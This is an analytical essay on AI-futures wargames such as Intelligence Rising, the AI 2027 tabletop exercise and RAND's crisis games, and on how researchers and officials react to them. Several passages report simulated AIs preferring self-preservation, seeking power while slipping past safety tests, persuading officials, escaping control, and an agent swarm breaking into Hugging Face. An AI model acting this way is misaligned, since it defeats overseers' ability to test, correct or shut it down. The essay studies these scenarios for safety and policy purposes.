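Many of the recurring storylines involve racing, stealing or cheating. Companies typically spend the early turns recruiting researchers and choosing projects that speed up later research. The Chinese government and the Chinese company soon behave like a single team and often sit at the same table. American companies bargain with the US government and hide things from it. Governments mostly react to problems that AI products have already caused. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, may fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

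Hacking often became decisive late in the game. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and it frequently shocked teams that had neglected their security and lost their lead. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories. Teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources then broke the agreement.

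Some of these patterns follow from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and they report that companies usually did outpace governments. The players contributed to this result, since they could have acted early and mostly didn't, but the designers had already decided what would happen in that case. The finding that players try to accumulate power also follows from the design, because players can win by having enough soft, hard or cyber power.

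In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting. No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about those concerns and had spent the afternoon discussing them in character.

If 40 teams faced this choice independently and none chose to wait, it is unlikely that more than about 7% of such teams would wait. This is strong evidence about people playing this game, but much weaker evidence about AI companies. All the teams played under similar rules, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the victory conditions among the mechanics behind the late rush by companies in the game. A team that deploys at the end of a four-hour session also finds out what happens, while a team that waits may gain nothing because there may be no further turn.

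The result could also mean different things depending on what the players were trying to do. They may have wanted to be careful but given in to the pressure of the race. They may have thought a real chief executive wouldn't wait, even though they would have waited themselves. Or they may have just wanted to win. A facilitator could ask the deploying team about this in the debrief. The result is evidence that a race can change what worried people do only if the first explanation is right.

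Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that when players paused AI development before anyone had reached AGI or its equivalent in AI services, the game often ended better, because there was time to check that the technology was safe. This is compatible with the finding about deployment, because nobody had a finished system when those players paused, whereas the teams at the end had one and were deciding whether to use it.

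It is hard to say how much the pauses themselves helped. The paper doesn't give the number of games with a pause or compare their endings with those of other games. Players who can agree to a pause may also be better at sharing safety research and avoiding wars, and either could explain a better ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe such caution as perhaps less realistic. Even when an agreement to slow down succeeded, the ending typically still depended on a dice roll.

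### Did players change their minds?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", which they had not expected. They think the game made it normal to discuss the possibility that AI will transform the world, a subject that might seem too speculative at work. They also believe players became humbler about strategy after seeing rivals wreck their plans, and came to understand the motives of the people whose roles they played.

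As Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out, these are facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. Players who have just spent four hours with the game's designer may overstate what they learned. The claim is also only that big changes are possible, which would be true if a handful of players had changed their minds. It leaves open how many did, in which direction, and whether they still held their new views a month later. Unlike the climate studies, this one has no surveys from before or after the games.

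The facilitators noticed that players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, and about catastrophe by the end. They value this shift as a sign that the game broadens players' views. But some of it may not reflect a change in beliefs about the real world, because the technology tree gives players more dangerous AI as the game goes on, and they have to turn their attention to catastrophe whatever they believe.

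The game may also have made players more willing to talk about a worry they already had, without making them think the danger was more likely. This could be one of its more valuable effects, particularly in an organisation where people hide such worries for fear of sounding eccentric.

The facilitators say that players often arrive with some confidence about how AI will develop and leave with more appreciation of the uncertainty. An organiser could easily test this by asking players, before and after the game, for the earliest and latest years in which they would expect some milestone. If the facilitators are right, the ranges should get wider. If the ranges only move closer to the present, the players have probably come to expect faster progress without becoming less certain.

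Insurers may have had more room to change their views than people at an effective altruism conference, many of whom already work on AI risk, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups. It reports that players with technical backgrounds often focused on research breakthroughs, while those with policy or business backgrounds paid more attention to governance and markets. An AI researcher and an official could therefore spend the same session thinking about quite different things.

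Better evidence may exist. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say a separate project is using surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence on players. The 2024 version of their paper identifies this as a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues. CSER says organisers surveyed players before and after games and that papers would follow "shortly". Avin also promised further papers in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024). A search found no published version of the evaluation, though it may have missed one. Mani helped to develop the online game, so her study would not be fully independent either, but it would at least show what players themselves said.

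So far, the published evidence from players mostly covers whether they enjoyed the game. After the first 30 or so events, Avin and colleagues reported that most players wanted to play again and that many wanted to read more about the organisations and strategies in the game. One player liked it enough to write a version for others to run, in *AGI development role playing game*, with an extra team of AI safety researchers. These are good evidence of engagement, and writing a new version is a kind of action, but they don't show whether players' beliefs about AI changed.

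The best-documented changes of mind are those of the facilitators. They became much more concerned that an AI race could lead to war, because they had often watched the losing side attack. They also became more accepting of China winning such a race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. One reason was that players playing the Chinese government tended to take AI safety seriously, at least as seriously as those playing the American government.

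This is a strange basis for a view about China, because most of the people playing Chinese leaders were from Europe or the United States, and many of them already cared about AI safety. The facilitators may have mainly seen how such people behave when asked to play China's leaders. The facilitators know this, since they reported that players struggled with unfamiliar roles. Their views may still have shifted for good reasons, because running a game also involves years of reading and argument. But if 15 or 20 sessions can change the views of people who know how the game was built, a newcomer who plays once and never sees the rules behind the facilitator's decisions is even less protected from being swayed by it.

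Newcomers frequently resisted a scenario in which one company grows so rich that it can effectively control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this under the heading of misconceptions, and suggest that players may find such a future hard to imagine, although the East India Company once held comparable power. They also acknowledge that the players may have been realistic about how markets work. Organisers who want to learn from a game as well as teach with it have to take this second possibility seriously, because a player who objects may know something the designer doesn't.

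In the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, organisers tell players that they will experience dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development". This makes it a little harder for players to object to the game, though sceptical players ought to decide for themselves whether it is representative.

### A deliberately fast future

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. Avin and colleagues gave several reasons in 2020. They argued that role-play is most useful for exploring large and uncertain changes, and that dramatic change makes a game more engaging. The politics of 2050 or 2100 would be difficult to act out realistically, so they moved the technology closer to the present, where players would still recognise the countries and their disputes. They also argued that if AI might transform the world within decades,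 decision makers need to start preparing.

Experts disagreed widely about when the kind of AI in the game might arrive, and Avin and colleagues wrote that the game's sped-up timeline "may be less appealing to some". They told players about the bias towards fast, dramatic change in every debrief and began to explore versions with slower and less dramatic changes. They didn't report how many players had been put off, or whether AI researchers minded more than others did.

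In 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues explained more frankly that they had set the game's pace faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than the players expected, not to convince anyone that the game's timeline was accurate. AI then improved so quickly that, to their chagrin, the sped-up timeline turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates.

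After a game in 2020, the facilitator would have told players that it exaggerated the pace of progress. A player who took the warning seriously and went back to her old expectations would have ended up further from the truth than one who ignored it. The facilitator was still right to give the warning, because it honestly reflected what the designers believed at the time.

It is less clear how much credit the game deserves. The designers chose its pace for the effect on players, so its accuracy was partly luck. They also don't publish a comparison of the game's dates with those of real advances, which would let others check the claim. They do cite forecasting exercises in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which supports the general point that the usual expectations were too slow. The game's scenarios run into the 2030s, so the later turns,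 where most of the dramatic events happen, remain untested.

Other parts of the game were less accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had concentrated on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated new companies as occasional shocks, but start-ups later produced many of the most innovative systems. They had modelled a boom in AI products but had not foreseen anything quite like ChatGPT. A player who dismissed the game in 2020 only because its AI advanced too fast should probably reconsider. But she has no reason yet to drop any doubts she had about how its companies and governments behave, because the game's accuracy about the speed of the technology is very little evidence of whether a real company would refuse to wait.

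## Do AI researchers take these games seriously?

AI companies hosted four of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, but the facilitators' published impressions don't separate company players from the others. Individual researchers have written about a newer exercise from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to the project's *About Us* page, the team has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The project doesn't report how many players came from each group, so company researchers could have filled ten seats or a hundred of the 240 to 420 available in thirty sessions of 8 to 14 people.

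### How the exercise works

A session takes about four hours. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is running its own copy. The players decide what happens next. The project starts the story there because it considers this the last point in its scenario that comes close to a robust prediction.

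*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a game in which players take the parts of the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. Each half-hour turn covers one to three months, whereas a turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years. The Montréal session opens in January 2028 instead of April 2027, with an AI that works like a remote employee.

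In June 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, about a session in which he played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine his character's values. By his account, the result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity whenever the two conflicted.

The dice keep the facilitator from deciding that the AI is hostile, but the designers still chose what each roll means. If half the possible rolls gave the AI dangerous goals, about 15 of 30 games would feature a dangerous AI, and that count would reflect the odds the designers chose, not the real ones. The AI's abilities also grow at the pace of the project's own forecast. A researcher who doubts that AI will improve so quickly, or that it will have goals of its own, can learn from the game what people might do if she were wrong, but not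 whether she is wrong, because the designers built in both assumptions.

*AI 2027* is a forecast told as a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over improving AI and soon surpass people at everything. It has two endings, one disastrous and one less so. Its summary, which a user named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists wargames, trend extrapolations and expert feedback among the inputs. *AI 2027* says that more than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of different people, informed the story.

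The forecast also influences the exercise, which now takes its opening and pace from it. A game that ends much like *AI 2027* is therefore not independent evidence for the forecast, because earlier games helped to shape the story and the story then shaped that game. The same caution applies to the project's summary of its results. Most sessions end with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which is close to inevitable if the AI improves at the forecast's pace and nobody stops it. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The invasions and wars depend more on the players and vary more between games.

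### What technical players took away

Adler was already concerned about AI risk before the game he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He says that he, like many AI researchers, already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. He had also read *AI 2027* closely enough for the project to thank him as a reviewer. In introducing the essay, he says the role gave him a perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it.

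This could be useful to a safety researcher even if it didn't change her estimate of the risk. Security specialists routinely play the attacker to find weak points in a system, whether or not they think an attack is likely. But Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence would come up with. The weak points he found are therefore ones a clever person would find in an afternoon. A real system might find others, and it might not share the human player's wish to make something happen before the session ends.

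Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, played two versions of the exercise. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent country, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa thinks the difference came from bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, it is giving up a race it would probably win, so China is glad to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they feared opposing the United States. When China asks for a pause, it has much less to offer, since the United States has more computing power and influence abroad.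 Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side in the second game could have played more aggressively. But it had little time, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

Two games can't show that this explanation is right. The AI's goals came from a random draw in the second game, so the AI might simply have been more dangerous that time, and different players might have found a deal. But anyone can judge Kwa's explanation without having played, by looking up how much of the world's computing power each country controls and asking what China could offer in return for a pause. An argument like this is more useful to technical readers than a report that the AIs won.

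Kwa also noticed a technical problem in the second game. The AI sought power but kept to certain ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed the danger because they mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. He believes researchers don't yet have good tests for power-seeking or persuasion because realistic settings for them are hard to build, and he admits he doesn't know what to do about it. The game gave a researcher a gap in current testing to think about, one that would matter even if he found the rest of the scenario far-fetched, though it didn't prove that such an AI will exist.

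Kwa was more doubtful about how persuasive the AIs are. In these games, they tend to win people over so easily that everyone important has an AI adviser. He isn't sure real AIs will be so persuasive, though he thinks it plausible enough to plan for. He seems to have judged how far to trust each of the game's events, which is harder for a player who doesn't know the research.

A reader of his account questioned the technical set-up. Companies run thousands or millions of copies of a model, each with its own instructions, so the reader expected many AIs with separate goals, but the game had only a few. A player from the game replied that computing power is very unevenly spread. The copies that worked for OpenAI all had essentially the same instructions, and they made up about 20% of all the AIs at first and a little over half at one point. The five largest factions had around 90% of the computing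 power, the money and the access to powerful people, so a handful of players could represent most of what mattered. This exchange fits the guess that AI researchers will be hardest on the technical premise. It also shows that someone who knows the game can answer an objection to the premise, though a reader of an after-action report usually has nobody to ask.

Another technically minded player was less satisfied. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, this player compared the AI Futures exercise with The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix in which about 40 people play three rounds. The AI Futures exercise took more than six hours and The Endgame an hour and a half, yet the player may have learned about as much from each. In both, the player wanted a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies, but the results seemed to depend on the quick rulings of an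 overworked game master.

The post's main text, by a game designer new to AI safety, gives some reasons to distrust The Endgame. Nothing explicitly limited what a team could do in a turn, so OpenAI could release a new model just by announcing it. Some testers couldn't tell whether the team called "The AI" was a superintelligence or a group of people misusing one. Phoenix was due to present the game to AI executives at a conference that week. An executive who knows how much time and money it takes to train a model would probably notice that the game required neither.

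These accounts show that people who know the technology can find a few hours of play worthwhile and come away with specific ideas. Adler and Kwa were already worried about AI risk, so their accounts aren't evidence that games convince doubters. *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame* reports positive reviews, but people have to request a session, and those who do are probably already interested.

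### The doubters

An AI researcher who regards AI risk as science fiction has little reason to spend four hours on a game about it, and even less reason to write about playing it. Published accounts would therefore tend to come from people already worried about the risk, even if sceptics who played had hated the game. None of the players' accounts described here comes from a machine-learning researcher who doubted the risk beforehand, so they don't show how such a researcher would react.

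Critics have said more about the forecast. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives a second-hand summary of the reception of *AI 2027*. According to the comment, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, calls it narrative masquerading as forecasting. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disputes the timelines, and the economist Tyler Cowen thinks the project should have submitted the work to a journal. The project thanks Marcus, among others, for reviewing the text, so being thanked doesn't mean a reviewer agrees with it.

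Some of these objections also apply to a game. According to the Montréal listing, players build the most plausible branch of the future they can, so a researcher who thinks the forecast is badly wrong will also think that players are starting on the wrong branch. Marcus's complaint would hardly apply if the organisers claimed only to rehearse a crisis, since nobody minds that a game is a story.

The most detailed technical criticism on the blog comes from an anonymous engineer who calls himself a hardware person. He is fascinated by AI but exasperated by people who expect robots to take over the economy in a few years. He argues that however fast language models improve, engineers will still have to build robots one physical prototype at a time and chips one batch at a time, and that nobody can double the output of the chip maker TSMC within a year. He advises the project to bring in someone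 with a couple of decades of hardware experience.

He is criticising the forecast and doesn't claim to have played the game, but his point also applies to the game's design. The Montréal cast includes nobody who makes chips or builds factories, so the limits he has in mind enter the game only if the facilitator remembers them. A game could also leave out a real limit on AI progress because it would be dull to play. The designer who wrote about The Endgame considered adding TSMC as a role but suspected that it would be boring, since its only goals would be to make chips, perhaps expand, and avoid getting blown up.

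But his objection doesn't rule out every route to disaster. Kwa concluded that AIs in the game can take over the world early on through persuasion, which needs no robots. A fair test would have the engineer play a chip maker, with the authority to tell the other players how long their factories will take. If the game still went wrong in much the same way, he would have a better reason to take it seriously.

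The engineer had also thought the project was highly confident about 2027. The project replied that it had always given a range of dates and that its authors' middle estimates were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's at 2030 or 2032, quoted from memory. Such a range is hard to convey in a game, because each session has to start in a particular month with a particular AI, and players may remember that month as the prediction. Intelligence Rising's designers also set their game on a faster timeline than their own middle estimates, but they told players so in the debrief.

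Researchers may struggle to inspect the exercise before they judge it. One person who hoped to help build an online version asked for a write-up of how the game worked, saying that the *AI 2027* site contained "precious little mechanical information". The project's team hopes that millions of people will eventually play online, with language models in the other roles. If the published version let players change how fast the AI advances and how likely it is to have particular goals, a sceptic could enter her own numbers and see which disasters still occurred. However, she would also have to decide how far to trust a language model's portrayal of a president.

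In a reply on the blog, the project ranks targeting powerful groups, such as elite researchers, "maybe third", after getting the ideas right and explaining them engagingly to a wide audience. It relies on other people's prestige to answer the complaint that critics see the work as fringe. It says the concern is getting harder to dismiss now that leading companies say they will soon build superintelligence and some of the most cited AI scientists say it could kill everyone.

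### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies also run their own exercises. In the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately gaming out what would follow a catastrophe involving AI. They expect the catastrophe to be a large cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams there work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and Anthropic declined to comment.

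These exercises are better evidence that the industry takes crises seriously than that it takes games seriously. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company does not treat the scenarios as inevitable and uses them to prepare for a variety of circumstances, but many insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. If so, that expectation probably led to the exercises rather than resulting from them.

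Much of the planning concerns politics. The planners assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to restrict AI after a disaster, and the companies want to shape the laws that politicians would then choose. Curi describes the main activity as a race to educate members of Congress. An exercise with this purpose could succeed without anyone at the company asking whether its AI systems are safe.

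It would be different if a company changed a safety decision because of an exercise, for example by postponing a release after players failed to contain a simulated escape. Even then, the exercise might be evidence only about the company's readiness. Learning that staff need six hours to shut down a system is valuable even without a view on how likely the system is to escape.

Some researchers at AI companies are already worried about AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). For people like him, the open questions are what to do and how others will respond, and a game is better suited to exploring those than to estimating the probability. The researchers a game might convince of the risk mostly work elsewhere,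 or work at the same companies but aren't yet persuaded.

### What does persuade AI researchers?

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* in 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 machine-learning researchers eight introductory texts on AI safety and asked how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers tended to prefer technical texts written by and for machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was a series by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, on how AI systems gain unexpected abilities as they grow. They rated Joe Carlsmith's more philosophical argument, that AI might seek power and so endanger humanity, near the bottom.

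The study was a small pilot done before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so researchers may now have more patience with arguments like Carlsmith's. It also measured what its participants liked, not what changed their minds. But if those tastes have lasted, a game in which dice give an AI a survival instinct starts at a disadvantage. A designer could reduce that disadvantage by replacing the dice with a published experiment. The AI player's card might describe how a real model behaved in a safety test, and the players would then argue about what a more capable model would do.

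The Forecasting Research Institute tried a long debate instead. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with outstanding records, debated for about two months in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

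Two months of argument barely moved the study's participants, so an afternoon of play seems unlikely to do better. The comparison is inexact, because most of the sceptics weren't AI researchers and a game influences people differently from a debate. The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that they thought would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. A game can't answer that question, because an AI in a game avoids shutdown only if the players and the facilitator let it.

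Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), is more encouraging about games. Field found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both would help it reach the goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A game could teach this one quickly, because the person playing the AI soon notices that it can't reach its goal if it is switched off. However, it isn't clear that learning the idea would make people more concerned, since those who were already concerned may have read more about it.

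Field also found that the experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. This is a problem for any game in which someone plays the AI, because giving that player secret goals assumes the second view. A researcher from the first camp could enjoy a four-hour game and still conclude that she had learned only how a devious human behaves when playing an AI.

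None of these three studies tested a game. To find out whether a game persuades sceptics, an organiser would have to recruit people who hadn't asked to play, perhaps by paying randomly chosen authors from a machine-learning conference to take part. Half could play while the other half spent the same four hours reading the safety research behind the scenario.

More recent anecdotes suggest that direct experience of AI strongly affects how plausible people find AI scenarios. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes Anthropic employees who spend all day with rapidly improving models and are often spooked by what they see, while managers elsewhere use the same technology to write better emails and don't understand the fuss. This is a journalist's sketch, not a survey, but it would explain why people in some offices dismiss a scenario as absurd when it seems obvious to people in others.

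A real incident can have the same effect. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum recalls reading about AI risk for years and finding a famous list of dangers intellectually convincing, though it never felt very real until the swarm. The writer may not be an AI researcher, and a feeling is no more reliable after a news story than after a game. But the news story also contained evidence, because real agents had done something that many people doubted they would do, and investigators could study the records.

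A designer could base a game on such records. Players might start from the documented behaviour of the agents at Hugging Face and play the companies and officials who had to respond. A sceptical researcher could check the technical premise against published reports before playing, so she would have less to object to. But she would also learn less from the game about systems more capable than those agents, which are the ones she and the worried researchers disagree about.

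## Do policymakers take games about advanced AI seriously?

Policymakers take the time to play these games. Since 2025, American civil servants and military officials, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and members of the US Congress have played out a crisis involving advanced AI. It is much harder to tell whether the games changed any of their minds or plans.

RAND has run many of these games. Its players have to accept fewer assumptions than the AI Futures Project's do, because RAND's games don't depend on a forecast. Jim Mitre, who directs the RAND division behind them, once helped the Pentagon set up its digital and AI office. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he says he doesn't know how AI will develop over the next five years. He argues for preparing because AGI may arrive and would matter enormously if it did. He also thinks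 technologists are a little out of their depth on national security, and that many people in national security aren't up to speed on AI.

### Advice for the President

RAND modelled its "Day After AGI" games on one of its older crisis exercises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that RAND did this because the effects of AGI are so uncertain that US policy will probably be shaped more by particular crises than by laws passed in advance. They argue that the government should therefore work out now what it would want to have ready.

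The games run on RAND's Infinite Potential platform. Each lasts two hours, takes 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation, which lets RAND repeat it with many groups. In the usual version, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in emergencies. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything it doesn't mention stays as it is today.

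RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers have struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. There are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the committee must decide what to recommend to the President.

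In all four games, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the right response depended on the culprit. If it was China, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act forcefully to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI that had escaped human control, the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks, which it could hardly ask for while mobilising against China. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and cutting off data centres that the attackers might have reached.

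The second turn takes place a week later, when the expert returns and explains that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories, and nobody knows their goals. The players now wanted to fight back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In every game, they said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communication networks it would need to arrange any of this. Two groups debated the role of ordinary citizens. Some players wanted to encourage people to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others objected that the country would need those machines to recover.

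RAND's analysts then compared the notes from the four games and listed what the players had wished for. The list includes a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and trace its origin, backups for critical infrastructure, a plan for shutting down vulnerable systems, and a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for discussing rogue AI.

This fits the guess that officials will mostly ask whose problem it is and what they can do about it. An AI researcher might have begun by asking at length how the agents copied themselves into a water plant. But RAND's notetakers were looking for issues, capabilities and plans, so they probably recorded practical questions more readily than doubts about the premise. The designers also contributed to the demand for better ways to trace an attack by withholding the culprit's identity for a whole turn.

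The four games also didn't test whether anything on the list would help. Smith and colleagues suggest testing this in future runs, for example by giving players a way to trace the attack quickly. Learning the culprit's identity within the hour might help a committee make better decisions, or it might only speed them up.

### Officials and analysts

RAND invited serving officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments. Most of those who came were civil servants, and several were military officials. Former officials also took part, including former deputy secretaries. But the 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations outnumbered the 17 current and former officials.

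The officials were also unevenly spread across the games. One game's 11 players were all current or former officials, while another game had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior analysts. Smith and colleagues count current and former officials together, so fewer than 17 players, perhaps far fewer, worked in government at the time.

This affects how much weight to give a finding that came up in every game. If officials and junior analysts at separate tables both ask for a shutdown plan, the need may be obvious to anyone who thinks about the crisis for two hours, or the briefing may have steered both groups towards it. Neither explanation depends on the officials' experience of government. That experience would show up where the two groups gave different advice, but the published findings don't report the groups separately.

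How RAND recruited players also limits what we can infer from attendance. RAND started with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy and added agencies whose work AGI might affect. It then invited people who had shown an interest in AI or been recommended by other invitees. An official who thinks AGI is a fantasy could still have been invited, but this process could easily have missed her, and she could have declined.

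RAND's later games mostly drew players from a wider public. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI's safety and its effect on jobs, first with a propaganda campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They thought the propaganda worked without needing to be convincing, because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies.

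RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could put people out of work much faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They also saw that governments that rely on wage taxes would lose revenue just as more people needed their help. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from these games, then checked the results for accuracy and completeness.

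A RAND report on losing control of AI draws on another set of 26 games, with five scenarios. It lists what players thought institutions would need if public trust, the economy and technical control of AI all failed. Another RAND report describes the preparations that players thought Europe would need, based on 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios. Adding these numbers together would be a mistake because the same scenarios recur. Both sets of 26 games include a scenario called Business and Civil Society. The set about losing control also includes Cyber Surprise, which has its own RAND report. That report covers six sessions, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about it.

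The clearest examples of serving officials playing these games come from Europe. Shamir and colleagues developed their exercises with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and ran them in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded the company whose model criminals were using for cyberattacks. Shamir and colleagues explain that the officials could act against the company only by admitting their own failure. The officials also could not assess the model independently, so they had to rely on the company's account of the model's risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safety constraints and was much harder to monitor, so the government's influence over the first company was now of little use.

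The officials spent part of the crisis debating whether it counted as a crisis. Afterwards, they wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also wanted experts of their own who could test a model without relying on its developer.

| Exercise | Games | Serving officials | Former officials | Other players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Yes, mostly civil servants | Yes, some very senior | RAND and outside analysts |
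| Cyber Surprise | 6 | None mentioned | Yes, in some sessions | RAND analysts, outside experts |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | None mentioned | Yes | Law students, academics, RAND researchers |
| Economic effects | 26 | None mentioned | Yes | Business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts, think-tank researchers |
| Germany, the Netherlands, France | 3 | Yes, 15 to 20 senior officials each time | None mentioned | None mentioned |

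Officials from two other governments have helped to run exercises as well as play in them. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its own findings preliminary. In the United States, federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms ran a simulated attack on an important AI system in June 2024. Axios, in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), called it the first joint exercise of its kind. Helping to organise a game takes more commitment than accepting an invitation to one, so these two cases are somewhat stronger evidence that governments take the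 subject seriously.

### A war game for Congress

On 21 July 2026, members and staff of two US House committees, Homeland Security and the select committee on China, played a war game about AI and cyberattacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted it. According to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), a notice for the event, the public could watch the opening statements but not the game. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five of the lawmakers who played: the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández.

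The game begins in the summer of 2027. China launches a huge military exercise that effectively cuts Taiwan off, and American officials can't tell whether it is a threat, a blockade or the start of an invasion. The players then learn that Chinese hackers seem to be targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need to reach the region. They must decide which networks to defend first, and whether sending troops would deter China or make matters worse.

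The members played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. Its designers trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or the data it relies on, such as logistics software and the sensors that feed it. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

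In the first of three moves, the members spread their tokens widely, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. That could matter a great deal if troops and munitions were waiting to sail. In the second move, the members protected the main transport hubs, while Red Kraken hit the ports again and began attacking the commercial software that connects shippers, carriers and the military. In the third, it attacked the AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, which the members had left undefended.

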